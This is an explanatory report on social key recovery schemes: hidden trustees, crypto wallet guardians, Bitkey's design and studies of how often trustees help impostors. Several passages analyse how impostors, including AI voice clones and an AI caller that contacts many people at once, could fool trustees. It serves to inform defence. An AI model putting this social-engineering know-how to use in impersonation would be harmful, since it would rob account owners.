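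Apollo is also designed for owners who forget their trustees. After losing her phone, Alice buys a new one and gets back in touch with people as she normally would. Whenever she and a contact exchange details, her phone collects that person's data in the background and tries to rebuild the key. She doesn't need to remember the trustees, the threshold or the vault itself. With 150 contacts, 20 trustees and a threshold of ten, she would have to reconnect with 71 people on average if she approached them at random. If she remembered 40% of her trustees, she would need about 30.

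Her phone can't distinguish real shares from chaff either. In the single-layer version, each trustee gets one ordinary Shamir share and a hash of the key, which can confirm a correct result without revealing the key. So the phone has to try every combination of shares at every possible threshold. Thirty shares form more than a billion combinations, which took more than 25 hours to check on the researchers' test machine.

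The multi-layer version brings this down to 0.12 seconds. With the paper's default settings, it works as follows:

1. The phone splits the key into six random-looking numbers, called subsecrets, that add up to the key.
2. It divides each subsecret into six Shamir shares, any three of which restore it.
3. It distributes these 36 shares among the 20 trustees. Sixteen trustees get two, and the other four get one plus a piece of chaff.
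4. Every other contact gets two pieces of chaff.
5. During recovery, the phone tries groups of three pieces. When a group restores a subsecret, the fingerprint stored with the pieces confirms it.
6. Once the phone has all six subsecrets, it adds them up to get the key.

The phone never has to test more than three pieces at a time, and the 60 pieces from thirty contacts form only 34,220 groups of three. The phone mixes a different random value into each fingerprint, so two trustees who compare their data can't tell that they hold parts of the same subsecret. Mishra and colleagues prove that one contact's data doesn't reveal how many trustees there are, what the threshold is or whether a vault exists. The same holds for a group of contacts that has fewer than three shares of each subsecret.

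The data for 150 contacts take up less than 30 kilobytes, and a search took 155 seconds even after 850 reconnections. The main drawback is that ten trustees are often not enough. Alice might reach 12 and still have only two shares of one subsecret, which leaves her without the key. Nine trustees suffice in about 0.05% of cases.

Apollo's designers saw little use for verifiable shares, since a trustee who wanted to block recovery could send nothing. If Alice replaces trustees after falling out with enough of them to reach the threshold, she has to change the vault's key as well as the shares.

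### An impostor with the whole address book

Apollo depends on Alice proving who she is to each contact. Mishra and colleagues assume that she does this over an authenticated channel, for example by meeting the person or through "a phone call with the help of another friend". An impostor who clones Alice's voice can fool a friend over the phone, and that friend can then vouch for the impostor to the next contact.

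Apollo's convenience also helps impostors. In most recovery schemes the caller must ask for something unusual, such as a code or an approval, but in Apollo contacts release their share when they accept someone's new details. An impostor could write "Hi, it's Alice, I've got a new number" and confirm it with a short call in her voice, without ever mentioning recovery. The contacts have little reason to be careful, because they don't know whether they hold anything valuable.

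The protection therefore has to come from how many people the attacker must approach and how likely one of them is to report it. The researchers simulated several attackers against 150 contacts, 20 of them trustees. The strongest, which they call coercive, already knows 30% of the trustees and gets data from half of the people it approaches. Each person approached has a 5% chance of reporting the attack, which ends it. This attacker recovers the key at most 0.1% of the time, compared with 30% when nobody can report it.

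The 0.1% figure is low largely because of the reports, although the paper's abstract presents it as protection against someone who can get data from half the contacts. The 5% is an assumption, set at half the rate in a large study of phishing at work, and the researchers did not test AI impersonation.

If each person contacted has an independent 5% chance of reporting the attempt, an attacker who knows the 20 trustees and contacts only them has a 0.95²⁰, or 36%, chance of going unreported. If the attacker has to go through all 150 contacts, the chance falls to 0.95¹⁵⁰, or about 0.05%. Hiding the trustees among chaff makes reporting more effective because the attacker has to contact many more people who might report the attempt.

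An AI system that can hold 150 conversations at once could largely undo this protection. It can approach everyone, so it doesn't need to know who the trustees are. It could also collect the shares within minutes, before anyone's report had an effect, which would make the attack more like the simulated one in which nobody reports the attacker. Its success would then depend on the fraction of people it fools. If each trustee gives in independently and any ten single-layer shares are enough, an attacker who fools a quarter of people gets the key 1.4% of the time. One who fools half gets it 59% of the time, and one who fools four in five almost always gets it. The multi-layer version lowers these chances, but adding more chaff doesn't change them.

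Hiding would still protect Alice from a human impostor who has to call people one at a time. Against an AI that can contact everyone, Apollo would need to hold back the shares long enough for a report to stop their release. A mass attack would at least be easy to notice, since some of the 150 people would probably mention Alice's "new number" to the real Alice.

### Standards for dividing wallet backups

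In practice, people mostly divide keys to back up cryptocurrency wallets. A share that only one company's software can read could become unreadable if the company disappears. *Shamir's Secret-Sharing for Mnemonic Codes* (Rusnak, Vejpustek and colleagues, 2017) therefore proposed a common format, SLIP-39. It turns each share into 20 ordinary English words, or 33 for a longer key, which a trustee can keep on paper. The last three words are a checksum that catches any error in up to three words. The shares also contain a short fingerprint of the secret, so the software can detect when it has rebuilt the wrong secret.

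Developers were still implementing SLIP-39 in 2026. The pkg.go.dev page *go-slip39* (2026) lists a library for the programming language Go, published that February. The standard protects against copying errors and lost sheets of paper, but trustees must still decide whom to read their words to. If Alice learns that someone has obtained one of her shares, the safest response is to move her money to a new wallet, which makes all the old shares worthless.

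Paper shares can get lost for years without anyone noticing. The DeRec (decentralized recovery) Alliance is developing an open protocol that keeps the shares on helpers' devices and checks on them regularly. According to its founding announcement on PR Newswire in January 2024, half of the helpers can restore the secret, and the software distributes new shares when helpers join or leave. The owner does not tell helpers who the others are or how many there are. This makes it harder for them to conspire, but a helper who gets a strange call can't warn the rest.

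The DeRec Alliance describes the process as four operations: pair, share, verify and recover. "Verify" means checking that the helpers still have their shares, not checking who is asking for them. Anyone whom enough helpers accept as the owner can recover the secret, although the alliance promises that only the owner can. Helpers can include banks and notaries as well as friends, and an institution could ask for identification before releasing a share.

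The alliance is still recruiting and now lists more than 15 members, including Ripple, Hedera and Algorand. Genfinity (2025) reported that the blockchain network MultiversX joined in July 2025. The alliance offers members weekly help from an engineer to build the protocol into their products, but gives no figures for how many people use the protocol or have recovered a key with it.

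## How do cryptocurrency wallets use guardians?

A bank can often reverse a fraudulent payment, and Google can lock out an intruder and return an account to its owner. Nobody can do either for people who hold their own cryptocurrency. The network accepts any payment with a valid signature, even if a thief made it. A victim's best hope is usually that the thief sends the money through an exchange that agrees to freeze it.

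Owners who lose their key can also lose access to their funds permanently. Chainlink (2023), a company that connects blockchains to outside data, cites an estimate that people have lost the keys to some 20% of all bitcoin, worth over $60 billion at the time. Guardians are meant to help owners who lose their keys regain access.

### A wallet with a replaceable key

On Ethereum, the blockchain where guardians are most common, an ordinary account's address comes from the one key that controls it, so Alice can't change the key without moving to a new account. A smart-contract wallet is a program with its own address. It holds the money and records which key may spend it, and its rules can allow that record to change.

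Alice's key alone signs payments. Her guardians can only replace that key, but whoever has the new one can spend everything in the wallet.

In an example from Chainlink, Alice loses her hardware wallet, the small device that holds her key, while on holiday. She buys another, creates a new key on it, then phones one guardian, Bob, and video-calls another, Carol. Both conclude that the caller is Alice, and each sends the program an approval of her new address. An impersonator could have obtained the same approvals with a voice clone and a deepfake.

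Some wallets offer guardians for ordinary accounts too, through EIP-7702, a feature that lets an account follow a program's rules. But the original key still works, which *SoK*, the 2026 survey of key recovery, lists as a risk. Guardians could give Alice a new key after she lost the old one, but they couldn't shut out a thief who had copied the old key.

### Buterin's case for guardians

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, made the best-known argument for this design in *Why we need wide adoption of social recovery wallets* (2021). He set three criteria for a good wallet:

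- It has no single point of failure, meaning no one thing that lets a thief in if stolen or locks the owner out if lost.
- It demands little mental effort, so owners don't have to learn strange habits and stick to them.
- It makes everyday payments about as easy as in an ordinary wallet.

Most wallets rely on a seed phrase, a list of 12 or 24 words that can regenerate the key. This fails the first test, because anyone who finds the words can take the money. A multisignature wallet passes it by requiring, for example, four of six keys to sign every payment. But if friends hold most of those keys, Alice needs their help whenever she buys something. With guardians, she needs help only after losing her key, which is why Buterin preferred them for everyday use.

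In *Ethereum Social Custody*, posted on Reddit as vbuterin, Vitalik Buterin recommended guardians for small sums once the technology matured, and multisignature wallets for larger savings. He kept most of his own funds in a multisignature wallet. These wallets don't make the signers any harder to fool, and four deceived signers could empty one, often with no waiting period in which to stop them.

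Buterin wanted guardians to come from different social circles and, ideally, not to know one another. In his Reddit post, he also wanted them to live in different places and use different wallets and operating systems, so that one event can't disable or compromise several of them. If Alice died, the guardians could still find each other through her family. As with DeRec's helpers, guardians who don't know each other would find it harder to conspire, but they also couldn't warn each other about an impostor.

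Buterin also suggested that owners keep one or more guardian keys on their own spare devices. If a wallet has n guardians and needs k of them, the owner should hold at most n − k keys, so that the others can still recover the money if the owner disappears. With six guardians and a threshold of four, Alice can hold two. This also helps against impostors, although Buterin doesn't make that argument. An impostor who can imitate Alice's voice but doesn't have her devices must fool all four of the other guardians. But Alice also needs all four if a fire destroys both of her devices.

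Buterin also advised owners to test every guardian at least once a year, since people lose their keys and forget what they agreed to do. An impostor could use these tests as a cover story, because a request described as "just the annual test" sounds less alarming than one about a stolen phone. He saw some value in guardians who respond slowly, because attackers often rely on urgency. He also wanted guardians to ask a security question before approving anything.

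Guardians can usually see how much money they are protecting, because Ethereum balances are public and guardians need to know which wallet they are approving. Attackers can look up the same balance. By default, they can also read the guardians' addresses, according to IPTF, an Ethereum Foundation task force that publishes design guides for institutions. The addresses don't include names, so attackers still have to find out who the guardians are. Some wallets hide the addresses until recovery by publishing only a cryptographic fingerprint of the list.

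### A recovery on the blockchain

Each wallet maker can write its own recovery rules. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *ERC-7093*, proposed a common interface for them. It divides the work into four main parts:

- An identity is a guardian as the blockchain represents them. It can be an ordinary Ethereum account, a passkey or even an email address, so guardians don't need to own cryptocurrency.
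- A permission verifier checks that a guardian's signature or other proof is valid.
- A policy verifier decides whether enough guardians have approved and how long the wallet must wait. This part is optional.
- The recovery account is the wallet itself. It stores the request and eventually changes the key.

In their example, the owner has three guardians, A, B and C, with weights of 30, 30 and 40. Approvals with a total weight of at least 50 start a 24-hour waiting period, while a total of 100 allows recovery without a wait. Suppose that Alice has lost her key and A and B agree to help:

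1. Alice creates a new key on a new phone and gives both guardians its address.
2. Each guardian's wallet displays a readable request with the address of Alice's wallet and the proposed new owner. The guardians check that both are correct, then sign.
3. A relay service collects the signatures and submits them to the wallet.
4. The wallet checks each signature. It also checks that A and B are on the guardian list and that neither has signed twice.
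5. It adds up their weights. The total is 60, which is enough for recovery after 24 hours.
6. It stores the new address with the time when the change may take effect, and publishes a notice on the blockchain that a recovery has started.
7. After 24 hours, anyone can tell the wallet to finish. The new key replaces the old one.

The request also contains a counter, which goes up by one each time a recovery starts, so nobody can reuse the guardians' signatures later.

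In step 2, the guardians are supposed to compare the address with the one Alice provided. But if an impostor phoned them posing as Alice, they have the impostor's address, so the two match. The numbers also match when an impostor calls a Google recovery contact.

The weights make no difference in this example, because any two guardians reach 50 and no single guardian does. They would matter if Alice wanted to make one particular guardian's approval mandatory. Chainlink describes a wallet that requires Alice to prove she can log in to a social media site and one of two friends to approve. A voice clone might fool a friend but wouldn't get an attacker past the login, although phishing might.

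The rule that unanimous guardians can skip the wait is harder to defend, because an impostor can use the same voice clone on all three. Fooling the third guardian would then remove the owner's last chance to object. Skipping the wait makes sense if each guardian's approval is independent evidence, since three people are then unlikely to make the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues offer these settings only as an illustration, but the "Security Considerations" section of their draft proposal contains just the words "Needs discussion."

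### What the waiting period can stop

During the wait, the owner can cancel the recovery with the old key. ERC-7093 also lets guardians cancel it. This could help if Alice has lost her phone and an impostor reaches her guardians before she does. She can't cancel the recovery herself without the key, but her guardians can do it for her if they believe her.

According to IPTF, waiting periods range from 36 hours at Argent, an early guardian wallet now called Ready, to a default of 14 days in Candide's recovery add-on for the Safe wallet. *SoK* gives 48 hours for Argent's Vault wallet, which requires a majority of guardians. In Safe's own RecoveryHub, a recoverer chosen in advance can propose a new owner, and the current signers can reject the proposal during the waiting period.

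IPTF treats the length of the delay as a trade-off between a quick recovery and more time to notice an attack. Shortening the delay may save the owner less time than it seems, because reaching the guardians is also slow. In one study that SoK reviews, 18 people each gave physical pieces of a key to five confidants and later had to collect three of the pieces. Coordinating this could take days or weeks. An owner who has spent two weeks reaching three friends might tolerate another week of waiting, while an AI caller could reach all three in one evening. A longer delay therefore hurts the attacker more than the owner, as long as someone is watching for an attack.

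The wallet publishes the notice on the blockchain, but Alice won't see it unless her wallet app or another service alerts her. If an attacker starts a recovery while she is on a two-day hike, a 36-hour wait could end before she is back online.

If Alice cancels a false recovery, the attacker now knows which guardians are easy to fool and can call them again. She should at least warn those guardians, and possibly replace them. SoK finds that wallet designs handle cancelled recoveries, disputes and guardian replacement unevenly.

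### Bitkey: a friend with half of what is needed

Bitcoin can't run a program that changes a wallet's owner in this way, so Bitkey, a bitcoin wallet from the payments company Block, uses friends differently. The wallet has three keys, and spending the money takes any two of them. Alice has one key on her phone and another in a small device with a fingerprint sensor, and Block keeps the third on its server. Alice's two keys let her move her money without Block, which can't move it with only its own key.

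According to Bitkey's technical document on recovery, a user's iCloud or Google Drive account contains an encrypted backup of the phone key, which her fingerprint device can decrypt. If she loses only the phone, she signs in to the cloud account on a new one and taps the device against it. If she loses both the phone and the fingerprint device, she needs help from a friend, whom Bitkey calls a Recovery Contact.

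When Alice adds her brother, his app creates a pair of keys and sends her app the public one. Her app encrypts a copy of the phone key with a random key, then encrypts the random key with her brother's public key. She stores both results in her cloud account. Only his private key can decrypt the random key, but he doesn't have the encrypted copy of the phone key.

Recovery then goes like this:

1. Alice installs the app on a new phone, signs in to her cloud account and gets a six-character code.
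2. She contacts her brother and gives him the code. Bitkey doesn't notify him, so she has to reach him herself.
3. He makes sure that he is talking to her and enters the code in his app.
4. Block passes the encrypted random key to his app, which decrypts it and sends it back through Block.
5. Alice's phone uses it to decrypt the backup and now has the phone key again.
6. She connects a new fingerprint device and starts a separate process, Delay and Notify, to replace the device's key.

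If an impostor fools Alice's brother but can't get into her cloud account, the impostor has no backup to decrypt. Even if they do both, they have only one of the three keys. They could spend up to a daily limit if Alice had turned on payments by phone alone, which Block's server signs automatically. To take the rest of her funds, they would have to go through Delay and Notify.

A Bitkey owner can add up to three trusted contacts but needs help from only one, according to the current help page, *What are Trusted Contacts*. Bitkey's two-of-three rule applies only to the keys.

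The help page recommends contacting the friend "ideally over video or live chat". Live chat is an odd recommendation, because someone who has taken over Alice's messaging account could use it without even faking her voice. The page also claims that entering the code verifies that "it's really you", but anyone who starts a recovery from Alice's cloud account can read out the code, as with Google's number.

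### Delay and Notify

Delay and Notify also lets an owner who still has one of the two keys recover the wallet without a friend's help. Block turns it on for every wallet, and owners can't disable it. The owner proves control of the remaining key and waits, and then Block's server adds its signature to move the money to a wallet with new keys.

The document, written for the beta version, sets the wait at seven days. Bitkey's record of security fixes, updated in October 2026, shows that the wait was still seven days for real customers in August. Block sends a notice at the start, every two days during the wait and at the end, for a total of at least five. The notices arrive by email, text message or push notification, depending on what Alice set up, and include a way to cancel.

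If Alice objects with her other key, Block cancels the recovery. Anyone who tries to start another must then enter a code that Block sends to Alice's email address or phone number. This usually favours the real owner, but if Alice loses her device, email account and phone number, a thief who uses the device to start a rival recovery could leave the money permanently stuck.

Bitkey protects best when the cloud account, the friend and the notices are independent, but they may not be. Suppose Alice keeps the backup in Google Drive, gets notices only through Gmail, and has named her brother as a recovery contact for both Google and Bitkey. An impostor who fools him once might get into her Google account, and with it get the backup and control the inbox where the warnings arrive. A second call to the brother gets the Bitkey code accepted. The attacker still needs a new Bitkey device and seven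 days in which Alice suspects nothing, but three apparent barriers depend largely on her brother. Alice could avoid this by choosing a different friend for each role and turning on text or push notifications.

The seven-day delay also depends on software that Block runs, whereas on Ethereum the wallet's program enforces the delay. In August 2026 Block disclosed that it had fixed a bug that could let someone use a tool for test accounts to shorten the delay on another person's account. Block checked every request to shorten a delay and found that nobody had used the bug this way.

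That month Block also fixed a flaw in how owners enrol contacts. Alice's app and her brother's use a short secret and a password-authenticated key exchange, the method behind Apple's six-digit codes. This lets Block's server pass messages between them without being able to pose as her brother. According to Bitkey (2026), the app had picked this secret using a random-number generator unsuitable for cryptography. Under narrow conditions, someone who controlled Block's servers could have predicted the secret and enrolled themselves in the brother's place. Block found no sign that anyone had done so. A false contact would still have needed the backup in Alice's cloud account.

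### How many people use guardians?

There seems to be no published count of how many wallets have guardians in 2026, or of how many owners have used guardians to recover a wallet. *SoK* covers 77 recovery systems from the research literature. Only three of the papers include a user study, and only one reports use in practice. That paper describes a forensic tool for extracting data from wallets.

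The lack of figures is surprising for Ethereum, where researchers could count many of the recoveries from public records. Private systems such as Bitkey are harder to measure. Indirect evidence suggests guardians are still uncommon. According to Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik* (2026), Buterin was still presenting social recovery wallets in January as something for Ethereum to introduce, five years after his essay. A lack of reported thefts through deceived guardians could therefore mean either that the design is safe or that attackers have had few targets.

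### Are guardians easier to deceive than keys are to steal?

Rekt's *Social Recovery Wallets are Broken by Design*, by an anonymous author, makes the critics' case most bluntly, calling guardians "just a multisig of human error". A well-kept key can be practically impossible to steal, but an attacker doesn't need it if they can find the most careless guardians and persuade them with a fake email or a deepfake voice note. Guardians also die, stop answering and lose their own keys. The author concludes that cryptography should solve the problem of lost keys without adding more people.

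One voice note is not enough if the wallet needs three guardians, and the article doesn't mention waiting periods. It also doesn't explain how cryptography would help someone who has lost their only key. But its main worry is reasonable. IPTF, which recommends guardians in many cases, also considers social engineering the dominant risk when they are an ordinary user's friends and family. And some wallets have had much weaker protection than three guardians. In the 2024 theft from Loopring wallets, most victims relied on a single default guardian run by the company, according to Loopring's *Postmortem Incident Report and Path Forward*.

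Defenders reply that critics overlook the money people lose without any theft. In CryptoSlate's *Ethereum’s Vitalik Buterin calls for wallet security focus*, Buterin argues that a robust wallet has to protect against both loss and theft. CryptoSlate puts bitcoin losses from incidents at exchanges at about 1.2 million coins. If Chainlink's 20% estimate is right, people have lost the keys to more than three times as many. Such estimates are uncertain because the owner of a coin that hasn't moved for ten years may still have the key. Many people also lost their keys when bitcoin was nearly worthless and they had little reason to be careful.

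Both sides could be right about different owners. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Alice has a 2% chance of losing her key in a given year, and that her guardians would restore her access nine times out of ten. The guardians then have a 1.8% chance of saving her money each year, so they are worth having if the yearly chance of a theft through them is lower than that. Voice cloning raises the chance of theft but doesn't change the chance of losing a key. The risk of theft also grows with the balance, because attackers can see how much a wallet holds. Someone with a few hundred dollars is far more likely to lose a phone than to have attackers target the five friends who serve as guardians, but the reverse could be true for someone with millions.

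*Sovereign Social Recovery Mechanism*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, would let guardians help recover a wallet without letting them choose its new owner. Alice creates a second key in advance and stores its address in the wallet. Her guardians can transfer control only to that address. As with Bitkey, an impostor who fools all the guardians still needs something they can't give away, in this case the second key. A thief can't use that key without the guardians, so Alice can keep it somewhere convenient, such as a cloud account. If she loses it, she can replace it as long as her main key still works.

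But Alice is locked out if she loses both keys. A suggested exception would let guardians choose a new address after the wallet has been inactive for perhaps 180 days. That would be fairly safe for a wallet she uses every week, but people often leave their savings untouched for longer, and those are the wallets an impostor would most like to empty.

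## How often did trustees help an impostor before AI could copy voices?

In tests that Schechter and colleagues published in 2009, about 4% of trustees gave an impostor what the attack needed when the request came by email. When someone close to the account owner phoned instead, mostly a spouse or old friend, 45% of calls succeeded. The second figure shows how far trustees trust people they know, not how well they recognise a voice.

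### The steps before a trustee got a code

The tests used the Windows Live ID prototype, which required codes from three of four trustees. If Alice's brother wanted to help her, he had to go through several steps:

1. He visited the recovery site and entered his own email address and Alice's.
2. The service emailed him a link, with a warning not to forward any part of the message.
3. The link opened a page that asked why he wanted a code. The answers that suggested the highest risk of fraud came first, so that he would read them before choosing.
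4. If he picked one of the top two, the site described typical signs of fraud and urged him to phone or visit Alice. He could ignore this and continue.
5. He typed his name under a pledge that repeated his answer and spelled out what could happen if the code reached someone else. If he had reported a voicemail from Alice, he had to promise to give her the code only after reaching her in person.
6. The site showed him the code. If it was the first one for Alice's account, the service also sent the warning email to her other trustees and would notify Alice the next time she logged in.

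Steps 3 to 5 depend on the trustee answering honestly. The steps may make him stop and think, but an impostor who stays on the phone can tell him which answers to choose. The researchers did not test a version without the warnings, so their results don't show how many attacks the warnings prevented.

The researchers did make the situation realistic. The site was public and looked like a working Microsoft feature, although its codes could not reset anyone's password. Trustees didn't know they were in a study. They also didn't know that the account owner had named them, because the researchers feared they would ask about the system and discover it was a prototype.

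### Could the real owners get back in?

The first experiment tested real account holders rather than impostors. In spring 2008, a group of Hotmail users each named four possible trustees. That September, the researchers invited 43 of these users to collect codes from three of their four trustees within a week, and offered gift cards of up to $50 to the fastest.

Twenty-four of the 43 never reached a trustee. Thirteen of these never opened the instructions, and most of the others did not reply, were too busy or could not remember whom they had named. Of the 19 who reached at least one trustee, 17 obtained all three codes. Eight of them needed less than 100 minutes, and 12 finished within a day.

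Schechter and colleagues report a success rate of 89%, which excludes everyone who gave up before reaching anybody. Only 40% of those invited got all three codes. The real rate for locked-out owners is probably much closer to 89%, since people try harder to save their own email than to earn a gift card. Still, one participant who gave up complained that calling everyone would take an evening, and it would take a real owner just as long.

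One of the two owners who failed to recover their accounts had entered invalid email addresses for all her trustees. The other got two codes, but her remaining two trustees refused to help because she had first asked by text message. The site told trustees to distrust texts because they are easy to forge, and in this case the warning kept out the real owner.

### Owners forget whom they chose

Of the 18 participants who obtained two or more codes, 13 had to ask the site who their trustees were, even though asking added two hours to their time in the contest. They had named their trustees only four to six months earlier. Owners who need recovery after several years would presumably remember even less.

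Schechter and colleagues suggested several kinds of reminder. The service could show parts of the trustees' names, perhaps mixed with false ones to confuse attackers. It could tell the trustees about each other, so that an owner who reached one could find the rest. Or it could notify the trustees and ask them to contact the owner. The last idea has a security advantage they don't discuss, because Alice's brother would call the number he already has for her instead of judging a call from an unknown number. But if Alice has lost her phone, he may not be able to reach her, or the thief may answer.

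Account owners unlocked Facebook's reminder by naming one trustee, which Gong and Wang considered poor protection. They cite research in which attackers could obtain the friend lists of around 90% of users. Facebook allowed about ten guesses in a short period, but a patient attacker could wait and guess again.

*Web password recovery* (2018) notes that a person can remain a trustee long after the owner has stopped trusting them. Forgetting makes this more likely, because an owner who doesn't remember choosing a former partner won't think to remove them. A service that requires several trustees may also push owners to include people they trust less.

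Some people avoid choosing trustees at all. *A Comparative Long-Term Study of Fallback Authentication* (Markert, Golla and colleagues, 2019) describes a four-week pilot in which students had to enter three friends' email addresses and later collect two codes. Twelve began a reset and nine finished, after about seven hours on average. Some had entered three addresses of their own, which leaves an impostor no friend to deceive but also means nobody can help an owner who loses access to those inboxes. The full study, *A Comparative Long-Term Study of Fallback Authentication Schemes* (Lassak, Markert and colleagues, 2024), ran for 18 months and again found that trustees produced fewer successful resets than email or text messages.

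### A forged email

Schechter and colleagues worried that they would not attack their own system hard enough in the second experiment, so they asked Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher known for breaking systems, to help write the emails.

In both versions, the sender claimed to be locked out of Hotmail and to have named the recipient as someone who could help. In one, the sender asked for a code and told the trustee to report a phone conversation, because "this option gets you through the fastest". In the other, the sender asked the trustee to forward the service's email, which would let the attacker answer the site's questions in the trustee's place.

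Fifteen Hotmail users came to the laboratory and listed people they might choose as trustees. Each then opened a new Hotmail account in their own name and used it to send one of the two messages to each person on the list. To the trustee, the email looked the same as one from a stranger using the owner's name. The participants stayed for about another hour while the researchers watched for replies and calls. The participants later answered a survey about what else had happened.

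The researchers excluded trustees who knew that the participant was at a study. They counted outcomes for 89 others:

- 4 (4%) sent a code or enough information to get one.
- 52 (58%) contacted the owner, most often by phone.
- 33 (37%) gave no sign of having responded.

One of the four became suspicious after sending the code and called the owner. Some or all of the 33 may never have opened the email, so the success rate among people who read it could be as high as 4 in 56, or 7%. Either way, 13 trustees contacted the owner for every one who helped the attacker. Schechter and colleagues calculated from these figures that an attacker would very rarely collect three codes before someone raised the alarm.

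Their email was generic, with no personal details, and they acknowledged that a clever attacker might write a far better one. Gong and Wang took their average spoofing probability of 0.05 from this experiment, so their estimates of how attacks spread through a social network assume an impostor about as persuasive as this email.

### A phone call from someone close to the owner

The third experiment gave attackers the advantage of knowing the account holder personally. Schechter and colleagues recruited nine pairs: three couples, four pairs of friends who had known each other for at least five years, one pair who had been friends for a year, and a man and his mother-in-law. Each person listed ten possible trustees with their phone numbers. The partners then took turns calling each other's trustees to get a code or the email with the link.

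Both partners earned $2 for each trustee reached and another $5 for each success. The owner was present but not allowed to influence the call. Callers had to discuss any planned deception with the owner beforehand, and owners could stop a call at any time, though none did.

Leaving out trustees who knew about the study, the callers reached 42 people:

| Outcome, as reported by the caller | Calls |
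|---|---|
| Trustee gave a code or forwarded the link | 19 (45%) |
| Trustee was unable to help | 14 (33%) |
| Trustee was unwilling to help | 5 (12%) |
| Trustee was too confused by the request | 4 (10%) |

Only five trustees refused. Of the 24 who either helped or refused, 19 (79%) helped. Some of the "unable" trustees may have been making a polite excuse. Others may have been away from a computer, and a real attacker could have called them again that evening.

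Calls succeeded 14 out of 25 times (56%) when the caller already knew the trustee, compared with 5 out of 17 (29%) when the caller did not. The difference was not statistically significant with so few calls, but it is consistent with people being more willing to help someone they know.

It also means the callers didn't need to sound like the owner. A woman could phone her husband's brother under her own name, say her husband was locked out and ask for the code. Schechter and colleagues do not report which stories the callers told. But many trustees seem to have accepted plausible requests made on the owner's behalf, since the researchers proposed reminding trustees that an owner would never request a code through someone else.

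### Is 45% an upper bound?

Schechter and colleagues believed that the attackers they had hoped to model would succeed less often than the study's callers, who knew the owners and their trustees better. That was reasonable in 2009, when a stranger could not easily phone Alice's brother in Alice's voice. If Alice's husband calls, her brother may wonder why she isn't calling herself. A voice clone removes that reason for suspicion. But a stranger using a clone knows less about Alice than her husband does and could make a mistake in conversation. The success rate for clones could therefore be higher or lower than 45%.

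The figure is also imprecise. If the 42 calls had been independent, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 31% to 60%. The uncertainty is probably larger, because nine pairs of people made all the calls, so the calls were not independent and one persuasive caller could account for several successes. The email results have the same problem, since all the trustees came from only fifteen owners.

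Another limitation is that the trustees had never heard of their role. Schechter and colleagues suspected that asking trustees to opt in by email would make them more careful. Google's recovery contacts, and most of Apple's, now have to accept an invitation, so they may be harder to deceive than the trustees of 2009. But a contact who expects to be asked for help may also find the call less strange. The researchers also noted that an attacker who broke into a trustee's inbox could search it for the invitation and learn whose account that person could help recover.

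The phone test also has no figure comparable to the 52 trustees who contacted the owner after the forged email. The owner was in the same room as the caller, and the researchers let the trustee speak to the owner once the call was over, so we can't know how many trustees would have mentioned the call later, or how soon.

Two years later, Reeder and Schechter (2011) stressed that fewer than half of the calls had produced a code. They suggested that a service could ask for both one trustee's help and the answer to a security question. For half of the questions in their earlier research, an acquaintance whom the owner did not trust could guess the answer at least 15% of the time. If the two checks were independent, an impostor would pass both about 7% of the time (45% × 15%). But a husband who can talk his wife's brother into giving him a code probably also knows the name of her first school,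 so the question would do little to stop the callers who succeeded in the test.

### Later tests with impostors

There seems to be no published repeat of the 2009 phone test with cloned voices. A few later experiments tested parts of the problem.

Libonati, Caine and colleagues tested a precursor of the deepfake video call in 2014, in *Defending Against Device Theft with Human Notarization*. In their system, someone who wanted to use the passwords or keys on a phone first had to convince another person over video that they were its owner. In an experiment with 56 participants, those acting as verifiers chatted with strangers and had to pick the matching face from three photos and judge whether the video was live. In some chats, a participant spoke in their own voice through an avatar animated from a photo of someone else.

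The verifiers accepted roughly 24% of the avatars and failed to accept roughly 24% of the real people when the acceptance rule was set to make the two errors about equally common. Combining two verifiers' judgements reduced both errors to about 12%. About half of the verifiers used checks that could not have exposed the avatar, such as asking what time it was, because a live person supplied the voice and could answer any question. Others asked for a funny face or a wave, which tested the picture.

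These results don't apply directly to Alice's brother, who knows her face and would probably have spotted a crude avatar more easily than a stranger. The verifiers also didn't know the real owner's voice, so they couldn't detect the impostor by sound.

In a later experiment, reported in *Towards In-Band Non-Cryptographic Authentication* (2020), Dabbour and Somayaji recruited 22 pairs of friends, relatives or partners, put the members of each pair in separate rooms and had them text each other. One member had to approve or decline fictional payments. The requests came sometimes from the other member and sometimes from the experimenter, who could read the pair's earlier messages and reuse phrases and facts from them.

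The participants made the right decision 72.9% of the time. This figure combines accepting the partner with rejecting the impostor, so it does not measure how often an impostor succeeded. Dabbour and Somayaji warn that it is unlikely to generalise. The participants also knew that an impostor was taking part, whereas a trustee who gets a call about a lost phone has no such warning.

Results varied widely between pairs. One participant recognised their partner in 12 of 13 exchanges but caught the impostor in only 4 of 8. The experimenter fooled this participant by resending the partner's last message word for word, which the participant took for a glitch in the game. A participant in another pair made no mistakes, and soon replied "nah nah you a fake" even though the experimenter had copied the pair's slang.

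Participants relied on shared knowledge, past events and plans far more often than on writing style. For example, they asked each other which city they had bought bubble tea in, and then which part of the city. The experimenter had only a few minutes of conversation to study. An attacker with years of messages from a stolen account could have answered many more of these questions.

The security researcher Ashar Javed tried a "Trusted Friend Attack" on 250 Facebook accounts, but this did not test trustees' judgement. According to Markert and colleagues, the weakness was that people could choose their helpers after losing access, so an attacker could pick recently added fake friends under the attacker's control. Facebook restricted the choice in its 2013 redesign.

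*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) used an AI caller named ViKing. Participants played a secretary at an invented company and received three calls of up to ten minutes each. In the malicious call, ViKing posed as another company's chief executive, an IT specialist or an HR employee, and tried to obtain a private phone number, a login or a social security number. The information was part of the role-play, and ViKing did not pretend to be anyone the participants knew.

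## How well can AI pass for someone the trustee knows?

Researchers have tested voice imitation far more thoroughly than imitation of faces, writing or memories. In two studies from 2025 and 2026, listeners accepted a voice clone as the real speaker in roughly 60% to 80% of comparisons, and each clone needed only one or two short recordings. Most of those listeners didn't know the speaker, but a trustee does. Live video fakes run on a single computer with a gaming graphics card, but there seems to be no published figure for how often they deceive a friend.

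### Matching a voice to a person

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 people in the United States. They gave two short recordings of each speaker to a commercial service that costs as little as $5 a month. 304 listeners, who didn't know that some of the voices were artificial, heard pairs of clips in which the words differed and judged whether both voices belonged to the same person. The typical listener judged a clone and its real speaker to be the same person 83% of the time, and about a quarter of listeners did so for every clone they heard.

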